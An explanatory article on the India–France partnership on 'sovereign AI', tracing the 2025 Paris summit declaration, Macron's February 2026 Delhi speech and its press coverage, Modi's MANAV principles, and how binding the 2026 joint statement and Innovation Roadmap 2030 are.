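# The India–France partnership on sovereign and inclusive AI: the February 2026 announcement and what followed

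## What led to the announcement in Delhi?

The India–France partnership on artificial intelligence (AI) is a programme of declarations, joint research centres and official talks that the two governments have built up since early 2025. It drew wide attention on 19 February 2026, when the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told an international summit in New Delhi that France and India shared a vision of "sovereign AI", meaning roughly AI that a country can build, run or control without depending on a foreign supplier. News reports described the speech as a promise to build a joint framework for AI. The two countries' leaders had made much the same promise in Paris a year earlier. It built on a strategic partnership that was 28 years old by the time of the Delhi speech.

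### An old partnership and a lopsided field

India and France launched that partnership on 26 January 1998. According to the *India-France Bilateral Brief* from India's Ministry of External Affairs, it was India's first with a Western country and was meant to strengthen each side's strategic autonomy, meaning its freedom to make decisions without depending on a larger power. It focused mainly on defence, civil nuclear energy and space. In July 2023, for the partnership's 25th anniversary, the two governments adopted the Horizon 2047 Roadmap, a plan that runs to the centenary year of Indian independence. The joint statement of January 2024, reproduced by the alumni network France Alumni in *India - France Joint Statement*, again listed sovereignty and a "multipolar world" among the two countries' shared beliefs.

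The relationship between India and France depends more on politics and defence than on business. Trade between the two countries came to €12.67 billion in 2024–25, more than double the level a decade earlier, but French firms supplied only 1.61 percent of the foreign direct investment India received between 2000 and 2025, by the ministry's figures. AI was a late addition to the agenda.

The state of the industry made AI attractive as a common cause. Much of the industry now depends on language models, AI systems trained on text to produce and interpret language. Small ones can run on a phone, while large ones need data centres. Ancenys and Baladi write in *Towards a Franco-Indian alliance based on shared principles for artificial intelligence* that 73 percent of foundation models (the general-purpose models on which others build products) came from the United States in 2025 and 15 percent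 from China. They worry about rules as much as market share. They argue that technology moves faster than law, so whoever designs the models in effect decides how they behave, while everyone else is only a customer.

Each country had something the other lacked. India had built digital public infrastructure for 1.4 billion people, meaning shared digital systems, such as those for identity and payments, on which public bodies and private firms can build services. France had its own AI model developer, Mistral, and surplus nuclear electricity for data centres. In the speech that vie-publique.fr published as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), Macron said that France and India also wanted to work with "the great US players" and with China. A few minutes later, he urged European companies to buy European. These two positions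 are in tension, but both have persisted since.

### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The setting was a series of international AI summits. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in May 2024, and France the third in Paris in February 2025. The fourth, in New Delhi, was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The series began as a modest meeting about the safe use of AI and had become what Kapoor (2026), in *India AI summit*, called an "all-purpose jamboree trade fair where safety is just one aspect".

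Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Officials from the two countries had already been working together on it. Abhishek Singh of India's electronics and IT ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry led a preparatory group on AI governance. According to their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the group met for seven months and brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations.

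Modi gave the opening address at the plenary. According to the summary published by the Embassy of India in Paris (2025), he called for common standards to manage AI's risks and for access to the technology for all, "especially the Global South", and offered to share India's experience with digital public infrastructure. He also announced that India would host the next summit. Macron's main announcement was €109 billion of private investment in AI in France, much of it for data centres.

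The summit ended with a non-binding text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which was the first big diplomatic product of the Franco-Indian pairing. Krishnamurthy's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reports that India, China, the European Commission and more than 50 other countries signed it, but the United States, whose companies lead in AI, and the United Kingdom did not. KrASIA's *Modi calls for AI governance and standards at Paris AI summit* puts the signatories at more than 100 countries, which looks like a confusion with the number attending.

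### The 2025 AI declaration

During the same visit, Modi and Macron issued their own text, the India–France Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which the 2026 texts refer back to. NewsDrum's *India, France seek to ensure standards governing AI use reflect democratic values* quotes the declaration's general aim, which is that norms and standards governing AI use "reflect democratic values".

An agency report in Lokmat Times, *India and France seek to ensure AI norms "reflect democratic values"* (2025), gives the fullest account of the clauses. In the opening principles, the two countries want a framework for developing AI in the public interest that respects human rights and complies with the law on intellectual property, privacy and personal data. AI should not produce discrimination or spread disinformation. Developers should have transparent rules and control procedures, especially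 for their training data. Generative AI should support linguistic and cultural diversity. All countries should have free and open resources, to keep the technology from being concentrated in a few hands.

That last clause comes closest to what Macron would later call sovereignty, although the word does not appear in the agency's account. The remedy in 2025 was openness, which is not quite the same, because a country can use a free model without controlling who makes the next one.

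Then come the promised actions:

- industrial partnerships, for example in electronic components and computing capacity, which in AI largely means GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips on which developers train and run most models;
- research partnerships to build large language models that anyone may reuse, trained to support the two countries' languages;
- academic research on the social consequences of AI;
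- support for civil society initiatives, and exchanges among entrepreneurs, researchers and public officials;
- closer work on child safety online, linking projects that the two governments already support;
- digital public infrastructure for AI, with common resources in data, data protection, open-source tools and training.

The agency's report gives no budget, deadline or responsible body for any of these items. The firmer promises of that week were in separate documents. The Embassy of India in Paris' *List of Outcomes* (2025) includes a letter of intent (a signed plan to cooperate that normally creates no legal obligation) between India's science department and Inria, the French computer science institute, to set up an Indo-French centre for the digital sciences. It also includes an agreement to host ten Indian startups at Station F, a startup campus in Paris. Ten startups began a four-month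 programme there in May 2025.

According to the official joint statement on Modi's visit, published by the Embassy of India in Paris (2025), the leaders "launched an India-France Roadmap" on AI. This is probably another name for the declaration, since a roadmap would normally have included dates. The passage appears under the heading "Partnership for Security and Sovereignty", alongside fighter engines and submarines, so the two governments were already classing AI as a sovereignty issue a year before the Delhi speech.

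### What the policy roundtables proposed

A smaller group below leader level met three times in 2025 to work out what cooperation might involve. The meetings followed a "track 1.5" format, in which officials talk with companies and academics but do not negotiate.

The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, which advises the Indian government on science policy, ran the roundtable series with the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru and other partners. Singh and the French consul general, Marc Lamy, chaired the first roundtable, held behind closed doors at the institute on 25 January 2025. Verdier and Amit Shukla of India's foreign ministry led the second, a side event of the Paris summit held at Sciences Po on 10 February. Indian and French companies took part in the first meeting, including the IT firms Atos-Eviden and Sopra Steria, which had an interest in the outcome.

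*India-France AI Policy Roundtable*, the official record from the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser to the Government of India, lists eighteen themes from two 90-minute sessions. Speakers could hardly have discussed them all in depth, but some of their proposals were specific. They wanted to treat AI itself as digital public infrastructure, combining India's experience of identity and payment systems with France's experience of data protection, and to use the result in health, education and public administration. They also discussed federated computing, in which separate sites pool their machines, and language models for the many languages of both countries. They named energy and health as the priority sectors and noted that there was no structured way to arbitrate disputes over data that crosses borders.

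The participants disagreed about sovereign models. Some saw them as a natural step towards strategic autonomy, while others feared that every country building its own would fragment the field and create barriers to the kind of collaboration they had come to discuss. The record's call for "balanced and interoperable approaches" does not resolve this disagreement.

Shukla and Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for AI, co-chaired the third roundtable in November 2025, again in Bengaluru. The discussion had moved towards computing capacity, industrial partnerships and research exchange. IndBiz's *India-France hold third AI policy roundtable ahead of AI Impact Summit 2026* (2025) reported that the results would feed into the Delhi summit. In January 2026 India's junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, went to Paris for a preparatory event and met the French minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff.

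### Macron's visit, 17 to 19 February 2026

Macron's fourth visit to India began in Mumbai, where he had not been before as president. On 17 February he paid tribute to the victims of the 2008 terrorist attacks there, according to Opinion Internationale's *Looking Back at Emmanuel Macron's Visit to India* (2026). The official programme, PMINDIA's *PM to meet French President Macron in Mumbai on 17 February* (2026), scheduled the two leaders' talks for about 3:15 pm. They raised relations to a "Special Global Strategic Partnership". The German broadcaster DW (2026) reported that Macron, without naming a particular power, told reporters that neither country wanted to "be subjected to any form of hegemony".

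Later that day, Modi and Macron opened the India–France Year of Innovation at the Gateway of India in Mumbai (Lokmat Times, *PM Modi, President Macron launch India-France Year of Innovation 2026*, 2026). A year earlier, they had planned to open it in New Delhi in March. Modi cited the new joint centres for AI in health and for digital science as examples of "futuristic" cooperation in posts that accompany PMINDIA's *PM's press statement during the Joint Press Statement* (2026).

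On Wednesday 18 February, Macron and the Indian health minister, Jagat Prakash Nadda, opened a joint centre for AI in health. It is based at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences, a leading public hospital and medical school in New Delhi. Sorbonne University and the Paris Brain Institute run the centre with the hospital, and the three signed a memorandum of understanding during the trip, according to Sorbonne University's *Inauguration of the Franco-Indian Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Global Health* (2026). French and Indian universities also held a two-day symposium on the campus. At the inauguration, Macron spoke of computing capacity and talent, which The Tribune's *India, France launch Indo-French Centre for AI in Health at AIIMS Delhi* paraphrased as "sovereign AI capacity". The phrase appeared in the Indian press a day before the summit speech.

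On Thursday 19 February Macron addressed the summit's leaders' session. Modi spoke after him and presented MANAV, an Indian framework for AI governance whose five letters stand for ethics, accountability, national sovereignty, inclusion and legitimacy. Macron left that evening. India's foreign ministry counted more than 20 outcomes from the visit, across the whole relationship and not just AI (News On AIR, *French President Emmanuel Macron departs from India*, 2026).

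### The AI Impact Summit and its declaration

The summit where that speech was given drew 20 world leaders, 45 ministerial-level delegations and 100 countries, according to the foreign ministry's spokesman, Randhir Jaiswal, in Asianet Newsable's *India AI Impact Summit a grand success, says MEA's Randhir Jaiswal*. NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* gives the government's figure for in-person attendance as about 600,000, which must include visitors to the public exhibition. The exhibition closed to the public for the leaders' day and ran one day longer to make up for it, so some sources date the summit 16 to 20 February and others 16 to 21 February.

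Besides Macron, the leaders of Brazil, Spain, Bolivia, Mauritius and Sri Lanka attended, as did the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. DW listed the heads of the leading American AI companies among the guests, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia cancelled, and Bill Gates withdrew hours before his keynote. The organisers told an Indian university to vacate its exhibition stall after a staff member presented a Chinese-made robot dog as the university's own work.

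The final text, the New Delhi Declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026), covers seven themes: skills, social empowerment, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources and economic growth. Under most of them, the signatories "take note of" a new scheme, such as a charter on spreading access to AI or a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trusted AI. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "safe", though safety was the reason the summits began and "safe" was the first adjective in the AI roadmap that Modi and Macron had launched in Paris.

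Endorsements of the declaration rose after the event, from 88 on 21 February to 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The ministry's list now has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. France, China and Russia are on it, as are the United States and the United Kingdom, which had not signed the Paris statement. The Delhi declaration's milder wording and its explicit respect for "national sovereignty" may partly explain why Washington and London signed this time. Legal weight cannot explain it, because the Paris statement was also non-binding.

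A group of AI developers, including Indian firms, also made two voluntary commitments. They promised to produce evidence on how people use AI at work and to test their systems in under-represented languages, as Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported.

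## What did Macron say on 19 February 2026?

Macron spoke in English for about 17 minutes, after António Guterres and shortly before Modi. The fullest record is Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026), an error-prone machine-made transcript. It gives the AI companies Mistral and Hugging Face as "MIPAL" and "Hugging Faith", and the Delhi hospital AIIMS as "EMS". In a passage on European industry, Macron seems to call Europe (or France) "the only country in the world" with some unnamed capacity, but this doesn't fit the surrounding text and the software may have invented it. The Press Trust of India report in ThePrint's *'Technology with humanity'* (2026) has cleaner versions of some sentences. For example, it has "bridging rather than dividing" where the transcript has "bridging racism dividing".

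### From a Mumbai street vendor to a shared future

Macron began with the story of a Mumbai street vendor who, ten years earlier, could not open a bank account without an address or papers. The vendor now takes instant payments by phone, free of charge. Macron called this "a civilization story" and credited India Stack, the collective name for India's digital identity, payment and data-sharing systems. He cited 1.4 billion digital identities, 20 billion payments a month and 500 million health IDs.

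He then said that in the year since the Paris summit, the United States had announced Stargate, a plan for very large AI data centres, and China had launched DeepSeek, a rival to the American models. AI had become "a major field of strategic competition", and the big technology companies, many of them in the room, had grown even bigger. But his central claim was that "hegemony from any quarter is not a fatality". "Fatality" here is probably the French *fatalité*, something one has to accept as fate. He said France and India must together take a path of independence and strategic autonomy.

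Most of what followed covered what an AI industry needs. On models, Macron said India had made a "deliberate sovereign choice" to build small ones that run on a smartphone, and that it offered startups 38,000 GPUs at low rates. Europe, he said, had invested in large models, especially those of Mistral, which he said was worth €12 billion. He concluded, "Both chose independence, and both were right." He was also open to American models, as long as cooperation rested on "mutual respect and independence".

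Macron listed French and European investment totals for infrastructure and praised France's nuclear electricity. He said that India trains hundreds of thousands of AI engineers a year and has 500,000 engineers in all. Those two figures seem inconsistent, and the second looks far too low for what he called the world's second-largest developer community. He said France was doubling the number of AI scientists and engineers it trains, had more than 1,100 AI startups, and was backing four quantum computing companies, each with a different technology.

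Macron said the Indian model was "truly revolutionary" in AI adoption. His examples were services for 200 million farmers in their own dialects, travel advice for 400 million pilgrims and AI diagnosis in rural clinics, all running on public digital systems at "near zero cost".

Macron then listed joint projects, starting with the Indo-French centre for AI in health, which he had inaugurated the day before. He also cited a partnership on hospital administration between St John's Research Institute in Bengaluru and a company that the transcript calls "Ash", probably the Paris startup H, since the letter is pronounced that way in French. He said France and India had launched Current AI, an initiative for "sustainable and sovereign AI access", and were now announcing an open hardware tool for translation into Indian languages and dialects. The Coalition for Sustainable AI, he said, had passed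 200 supporters, and the two countries were opening an international challenge for sustainable AI models with UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. He presented only the health centre, the translation tool and the challenge as new that week.

In the last part of the speech, Macron promised to put AI on the agenda of a summit with African leaders in Nairobi in May and to use France's presidency of the G7 group of rich democracies to promote an inclusive approach. He expected India to do the same as chair of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies. He said no country was "bound to serve only as a market" for foreign models. He also defended France's plan to ban social networks for children under 15 and told Modi, "you will join this club". Bloomberg Government's *Macron Says Social Media Curbs for Youth Will Be G-7 Priority* (2026) treats this remark as a call for Indian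 support, which is the safer reading.

He also praised a new AI partnership between India and the United Arab Emirates, which combines Indian engineers with Gulf capital, and compared it with Emirati investment in French data centres. "This is not dependency," he said. He ended with the promise that made the headlines, "India and France will help to shape this future together", and the Hindi cheer "Jai Ho!"

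### Did he promise a joint framework?

The Press Trust of India's story opens by saying that India and France "will jointly work to build a framework for artificial intelligence", but the agency did not present those words as a quotation. Further down, the story quotes Macron's closing lines, which match the transcript. In them, he says the two countries will help to shape the future and does not mention a framework. The agency's opening sentence also borrows his phrases about innovation with responsibility and technology with humanity, so "framework" is almost certainly the reporter's paraphrase of "shape this future".

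Other outlets expanded on the gloss. Rediff's *Macron calls for India-France push on responsible AI* (2026) ran the agency text under a summary that announced a "groundbreaking artificial intelligence framework" and listed targeted funding among its aims. Macron had mentioned targeted funding only as something AI needs in general. The Tribune's *Emmanuel Macron pitches India-France partnership for responsible AI* used "framework" in yet another sense, suggesting that the Indian and European approaches to building models could together offer a "balanced global framework". It also printed, as a quotation, a sentence about "financial access for millions" that does not appear in the transcript. Newspaper quotations are therefore not always reliable here, although the agency's match the transcript well.

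In their 2025 AI declaration, the two governments had said they wanted a framework for developing AI in the public interest, and a reporter who followed the subject could easily have had that in mind. Macron came closest to this in Delhi when he said France was determined "to continue to shape the rules of the game" with allies such as India. He did not mention a text for the two governments to negotiate, or a body, budget or deadline. So there is no India–France AI framework of 19 February 2026. Macron gave political backing to a set of existing and new projects, and the two governments' actual commitments have to be established from their written agreements.

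### The argument behind the speech

In his speech, Macron complimented the host and gave a fairly clear argument for why France and India should work together on AI. The argument rests on four premises, and he supported some much better than others.

Macron started from the claim that American or Chinese dominance is not inevitable. The day before, he had stated a more modest aim of not being "totally dependent" on either country's models, according to Lokmat Times' *India, France share "same objective" on AI innovation* (2026). As evidence for his claim, he cited existing alternatives, namely Mistral in Europe and small models and subsidised computing in India. These examples show that other countries can enter the field, but not that they can keep up. A high valuation for Mistral is better evidence of investors' hopes than of how its models compare with American ones.

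Macron next argued that talent and purpose can make up for a shortage of money. "The smartest AI is not the most expensive," he said, and he rejected the idea that a country needs $400 billion to be in the race. He supported this with a count of engineers and startups, which measures the supply of talent, not what talent can achieve on a small budget. DeepSeek, which had become famous partly for its low reported spending on training, would have been the obvious example, but Macron used it only to illustrate Chinese competition. He also listed large French and European investments and conceded near the end that "the money race is important".

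Macron had better evidence for his claim that open public systems spread the benefits of technology widely. India's identity and payment systems reach an enormous number of people, and the street vendor is a fair example of what that can mean. But this evidence is about payments. For AI, Macron gave the number of farmers and pilgrims the services are meant to reach, without saying how many use them or whether the advice is any good. Cheap digital payments may well make AI services easier to distribute, but they don't guarantee that the services work in a farmer's dialect.

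Macron's last premise, which he used to defend European regulation, was that safe markets win in the long run. His only support for it was "I'm sure of that." He said Europe was "not blindly focused on regulation", despite what some "misinformed friends" claimed, and could build a competitive industry while protecting citizens' data. The friends probably included the US vice-president, JD Vance, who had warned at the Paris summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the sector, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Macron tells AI summit he's determined to 'shape rules' with allies*. The investment Macron cited is weak evidence for his side. When he urged investors in Paris a year earlier to build data centres in France, he pointed to its talent, available land and plentiful low-carbon electricity, and promised that Europe would simplify its rules.

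### Checking the French and European figures

Macron gave four large numbers for France and Europe. The electricity figure is right, while the investment figures all need some correction or explanation.

According to the transcript, France announced "$109 billion" of AI investment in Paris, but the currency should be euros. The official text of Macron's Paris speech gives €109 billion, from French and foreign private investors, "for the years to come". The transcript doesn't show whether he misspoke in Delhi or the software mistranscribed him. A euro was worth well over a dollar by then, so the difference is not trivial.

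He added that France was "delivering" these projects, with "58 billion in 2025". No official French source gives that number. The closest match is in *Global FDI up 14% in 2025* (2026), from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. It counted $69 billion of foreign data-centre projects announced for France in the first three quarters of 2025, the most for any country, with the United States second at $29 billion. At early 2026 exchange rates, $69 billion is about €58–60 billion. The match could be a coincidence, but if Macron's number came from there, it measures what investors said they would build, since UNCTAD treats such announcements as intentions. The largest project, an AI campus costing about $43 billion, belongs to the Emirati investor MGX. Much of the capacity that Macron presented as a route to independence would therefore have foreign owners.

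Other sources show more clearly how far delivery had got. Observatoire des multinationales' *Follow the money*, citing the newspaper La Tribune, reports that the French government had "secured" nearly €90 billion of the €109 billion ten months after the Paris summit, though securing a project is still a long way from building it. According to the Ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026), a French government press release of 30 January, developers had secured 26 of the 63 sites that the state considered suitable for data centres. They were seeking 28.6 gigawatts of electrical power and had a site and grid-connection commitments for 5.8 gigawatts, about a fifth. Even the five "fast track" sites would need three to four years to get a large connection. Pledges have kept growing since. A list of investments that Euronext carried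 in June 2026 includes a promise by the Japanese group SoftBank of an initial €45 billion for data centres in northern France by 2031.

Macron said that "200 billion euros have been committed" for Europe as a whole, but "committed" overstates the European Commission's plan to attract that sum. The Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) describes the plan, which includes a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres. The Commission's initial contribution was to come from existing EU programmes, and public money was meant to take on some of the risk so that private investors would follow. More than a year later, the OECD's *InvestAI* (2026) still listed it as an initiative "to mobilise" €200 billion.

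Macron said that France had exported 90 terawatt-hours of electricity in the previous year. *Bilan électrique 2025*, a review by the grid operator RTE, supports this claim. It puts net exports in 2025 at 92.3 terawatt-hours, a record and more than Belgium consumes in a year. Macron had earlier given the same figure in Paris for 2024, when net exports were 89.0 terawatt-hours.

It is less clear that this surplus can power the data centres he had in mind. RTE attributes it partly to weak French demand, which is still below its level before the energy crisis, and expects such surpluses to come and go. If the 5.8 gigawatts of secured projects ran at full power all year, they would use about 51 terawatt-hours, more than half of the surplus. The full 28.6 gigawatts would use about 250 terawatt-hours, nearly three times as much as France exports. Data centres rarely run at full power and many of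 these projects may never go ahead, but the surplus leaves less room for them than he suggested in Delhi.

### Modi's address and the MANAV principles

Modi spoke in Hindi, as Masciaga, in *Macron*, reported for an Italian newspaper. The official English version, PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), contains no reference to France and no joint framework. Modi's subject was India's own vision, which he summed up in the acronym MANAV, the Hindi word for "human":

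- Moral and ethical systems: developers should build AI on ethical guidelines.
- Accountable governance: rules should be transparent and oversight robust.
- National sovereignty: data belongs to those who generate it.
- Accessible and inclusive: AI should be "a multiplier" and not a monopoly.
- Valid and legitimate: AI must be lawful and verifiable.

The sovereignty principle is less settled than the others. In the government's summary, PMINDIA's *Artificial Intelligence marks a transformative chapter in human history* (2026), data belongs to "its rightful owner", which leaves open who the owner is. The other version, "those who generate it", seems to favour individual users, or at least the people and firms whose activity produces the data. Neither version explains how a right over data leads to national sovereignty.

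The rest of the address was mostly about openness and trust. Modi compared AI to nuclear power, which can destroy or serve, and to satellite navigation, which suggests a route but leaves the decision to the driver. He wanted global standards, and labels on digital content, like the nutrition labels on food, so that people can tell what AI has made. He asked for AI that is "child-safe and family-guided", and didn't mention an age limit or joining Macron's club. He said cheerfully that India "does not see fear in AI" but fortune.

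Masciaga considered the two leaders aligned, and they did agree on inclusion. Both wanted AI to reach poorer countries, and both objected to a few companies or states controlling it. But Macron described AI as a strategic contest in which France and India needed to secure their independence. Modi complained that some countries and companies treat AI as a "strategic asset" and develop it in secret, and he asked the world to share its code and make AI a "Global Common Good". Macron's idea of sovereignty was chiefly about who builds the models and data centres, while Modi's sovereignty principle was about data. Modi also invited everyone, including American companies, to "Design and Develop in India". That fits oddly with a partnership against dependence on foreign technology, though it is sensible for a country that wants the investment.

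Macron later moved closer to Modi's language. At Bharat Innovates, another 2026 event, he warned of a growing temptation to "close up the AI models" and use them as a tool of power, according to The Tribune's *Shared ambition of reliable, open, safe AI*. He said India and France believed in cooperation and open models.

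## What have the two governments put in writing?

India and France made most of their 2026 commitments in two joint documents. The leaders issued the February joint statement during Macron's visit and adopted the Innovation Roadmap 2030 in Nice on 14 June. Both documents build on the 2025 AI declaration, and neither contains the phrase "sovereign AI".

### The February joint statement

The Indian prime minister's website, PMIndia, carries the full text. It ranges from submarines to museums, and most of its references to AI are brief. These are the passages that could count as commitments:

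- The leaders "expressed their commitment" to secure and trustworthy AI that serves people and the planet. They "affirmed" openness and a narrower global AI divide as important principles.
- They "look forward to" the launch of the AI health centre at the Delhi hospital AIIMS, with Sorbonne University and the Paris Brain Institute as the French partners.
- They "welcomed the announcement" of a centre for digital sciences in India. The parties are Inria and India's Department of Science and Technology.
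- They "called for early finalization" of a joint call for research projects in AI and applied mathematics. The department would issue it with ANR, France's research funding agency.
- They described cooperation on digital health as "promising", including a partnership between France's Health Data Hub, a state platform for medical data, and the Indian Council of Medical Research.
- They "welcomed ongoing discussions" on hosting more Indian startups, after the first ten at Station F.
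- Modi "reaffirmed support" for work on AI, among other subjects, in connection with the Africa summit that France and Kenya were to hold in Nairobi in May.

The leaders used the word "agreed" for a joint group on defence technology, cooperation on critical minerals and even easier digital payments for tourists, but not for any of these AI items. They attached no money to the AI items and no deadline, apart from the expectation that the health centre would open during the visit. Elsewhere in the text they set targets, such as 30,000 Indian students in France by 2030.

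Little can be inferred from a single verb, though, because the drafting is uneven. The leaders praise the success of an academic meeting held on 18 and 19 February, yet "look forward" to a health centre that Macron opened on the 18th. Different officials probably wrote different paragraphs at different times.

The 2025 joint statement, which PMIndia also carries, had placed AI in its chapter on security and sovereignty. In February 2026 that chapter covered defence, minerals, space and cybersecurity, and the AI research centres had moved to "Partnership for the People", alongside language teaching and art exhibitions. The leaders wrote that cooperation in "sectors of the future" should reinforce their sovereignty, but they didn't connect this to any AI project. Macron was about to present AI as a matter of national independence, but the text he had agreed with Modi treated it mostly as scientific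 and medical cooperation.

### How binding are these texts?

Governments choose between several kinds of document, which differ a good deal in force.

A joint statement records what leaders discussed and what they intend. Neither side can enforce it in court, but officials will face political pressure to report some progress before the next visit. A letter or declaration of intent is usually narrower. Named bodies sign it and say what they plan to do, often as a first step towards a fuller agreement. A memorandum of understanding normally goes further and sets out who will do what, sometimes including costs and staff. Most memoranda are not binding under international law, although the parties can make one binding. A treaty is binding, generally once each state has completed its own approval procedure.

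Whether a document is a treaty depends on whether the parties meant to create legal obligations, not on its title. The Tribune reported that Modi and Macron jointly signed the 2025 AI declaration, but the declaration is a list of shared aims, and their signatures alone don't make it a treaty.

PMIndia lists 21 outcomes of the February visit, seven of which are letters or declarations of intent. The clearest binding text is a protocol that amends the two countries' tax treaty. Once it is in force, it will change how the two states may tax companies and investors, who can then rely on it. The two outcomes that concern AI, the "launch" of the health centre and a declaration of intent for the digital sciences centre, are not treaties. The research call and the health data partnership are not on the list.

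India's science department and Inria signed a letter of intent for the digital sciences centre in February 2025. A year later the project was still at the stage of intentions, and the two sides signed a declaration of intent for the same centre. The research call has a similar history. The department and ANR signed a memorandum to cooperate in January 2024, according to the *India-France Bilateral Brief* from the Indian embassy in Paris, and two years later the leaders were asking for "early finalization" of the call.

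Even the dates in joint statements are only a loose guide to when meetings will happen. In February 2025 the leaders agreed to hold the third session of their space dialogue that year. In February 2026 they called for it again, and it took place in November. They also expected a cyber dialogue in 2025, then asked for one in 2026. The embassy's July 2026 brief mentions none since January 2024.

The non-binding texts still have value, because research institutes can work well together under a memorandum, and a treaty would be an unusual way to set up a laboratory. But if either government loses interest in an AI project, the other has no legal remedy.

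The February statement set up a yearly dialogue between the two foreign ministers to review progress. It covers the whole partnership, "in particular" economic security, global issues and exchanges between people. AI could come up under any of these headings, but the leaders did not single it out.

### The Innovation Roadmap 2030

The second main document, a four-part roadmap, is more ambitious, at least in tone. In the text on PMIndia, the two governments adopt it "as a framework to guide their collaborative efforts" in critical and emerging technologies.

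The first makes "trusted AI" a central pillar of the innovation partnership and contains three clauses. In one, the two sides promise to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems" in line with democratic values and human rights. Much of this wording, including the link to the UN's 2030 development goals, appears almost unchanged in the 2025 declaration, as quoted by ETV Bharat. The new part is a promise to encourage regulators, standards bodies and technical experts to work towards "interoperable, risk-based approaches to AI governance", including for the most advanced models. The governments add that this must not stifle innovation or "national development".

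Another clause makes child safety online a priority of the AI partnership. The remaining clause concerns privacy and data. It pairs French work on health data platforms and "trusted data spaces" with India's Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), a design for sharing personal data with the person's consent.

The roadmap's wording is firmer than in February. The two sides "agree to deepen" their work on child safety and "will develop concrete synergies". But on data sharing, they only "recognize" that it is central and that their systems "can support" it. The plainest promise in the roadmap is that France and India "will establish" an aeronautics training campus in Kanpur.

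The second part deals with academic mobility, including broader recognition of each other's qualifications. It repeats France's target of 30,000 Indian students.

The third part is titled "Partnership for technological sovereignty and innovation led growth through industry-academia linkages". It covers an existing joint research fund, a network for innovators, a startup exchange, the aeronautics campus, smaller companies and space. It doesn't cover chips or cloud computing, and its text never mentions AI. The governments write that access to each other's laboratories and support for startups will help in "securing their technological sovereignty". That may be true over a generation, but it would do little about the dependence on American and Chinese models that Macron had described in Delhi.

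The fourth is called a partnership for "AI and research-based solutions" in health. The Week (2026) summarised it as "AI-driven healthcare solutions", which overstates the role of AI. The partnership's only measure is consent-based sharing of health data, building on the pilot between the Indian medical research council and the Health Data Hub. The two sides want a design that they can extend to other sectors and offer to countries in the Global South. Such data could be used in AI systems, but the roadmap does not mention the joint AI centre at AIIMS, which Macron had opened four months earlier.

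### An annex with little AI in it

The roadmap ends with a list of 19 agreements, a number that also appears in the official accounts of the Nice meeting. The parties to these agreements are Indian and French universities, incubators and companies, not the two governments.

Most of the agreements have no stated connection with AI. The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Madras signed six student exchange agreements, including two renewals. IIT Bombay amended two memoranda to add work on startups. IIT Delhi signed four agreements, three of them on innovation and entrepreneurship. One of the broader texts, a declaration of intention, links the IITs and the Indian Institute of Science with Udice, a group of French research universities.

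The figure of 19 is a poor measure of cooperation on AI, because only one of the 19 names AI as a subject. That one is an "expression of interest" between IIT Gandhinagar and the carpooling company BlaBlaCar, covering AI along with transport, digital platforms and several other topics. A memorandum between Cyran AI and the engine maker Safran probably involves AI too, judging by Cyran AI's name, but the annex doesn't state its purpose. Some of the university agreements may also lead to AI research.

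### What the roadmap leaves out

The roadmap has no budget for AI or anything else. It sets no AI target and no date by which regulators should meet or data should start moving. No ministry is responsible for the AI pillar.

The roadmap has 2030 in its title but sets few dates. Elsewhere, "2030" appears only in the names of a French investment plan and the UN's development agenda, and in the student target, which predates the roadmap. The only precise dates are for two space events in September 2026.

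The governments have not set out a review procedure either. They mention the "possible establishment" of a steering committee, but only for the innovation network. They could use the foreign ministers' yearly dialogue to check on the roadmap, and senior officials did refer to it in November. Neither requires the governments to report what has happened to each clause.

The roadmap's lack of details and a budget is arguably normal for a document at this level. Leaders set a direction and leave the details to ministries, and a budget would have required decisions that neither leader could make in Nice. The roadmap therefore depends on another body to carry it out. The obvious candidate is the AI Working Group, which the leaders agreed to create the same day, but the roadmap doesn't mention it.

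### Is this the framework reported in February?

News reports in February said there would be a joint framework for AI. Four months later, the two governments adopted a document that they described as a framework, with AI as its first pillar. This may be the framework mentioned in the reports.

The evidence for a direct link is weak. In February the leaders did not announce that they were preparing an innovation roadmap. The roadmap refers to the 2025 declaration, the two AI summits and the opening of the Year of Innovation, but not to Macron's speech or any promise made in it. "Framework" is also a common word in diplomacy, and here it describes a plan that also covers student exchanges, aeronautics and space, of which the AI pillar is a small part.

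The roadmap is the closest thing to what the headlines described. It is a joint text, issued at the highest level, on how the two countries want AI to develop. It does not set common rules or fund a programme.

### From 2025 to 2026, item by item

Comparing the texts over 16 months gives a better idea of the partnership's direction than reading any one alone. The table below draws on the 2025 declaration and the other documents from that visit, the February 2026 statement, the roadmap, and the list of 13 outcomes from Nice on PMIndia.

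| Commitment | February 2025 | February 2026 | June 2026 | More specific? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI | Standards that reflect democratic values; transparent rules for developers | General commitment to secure and trustworthy AI | Cooperation between regulators and standards bodies; AI Working Group | Yes, but no members or dates |
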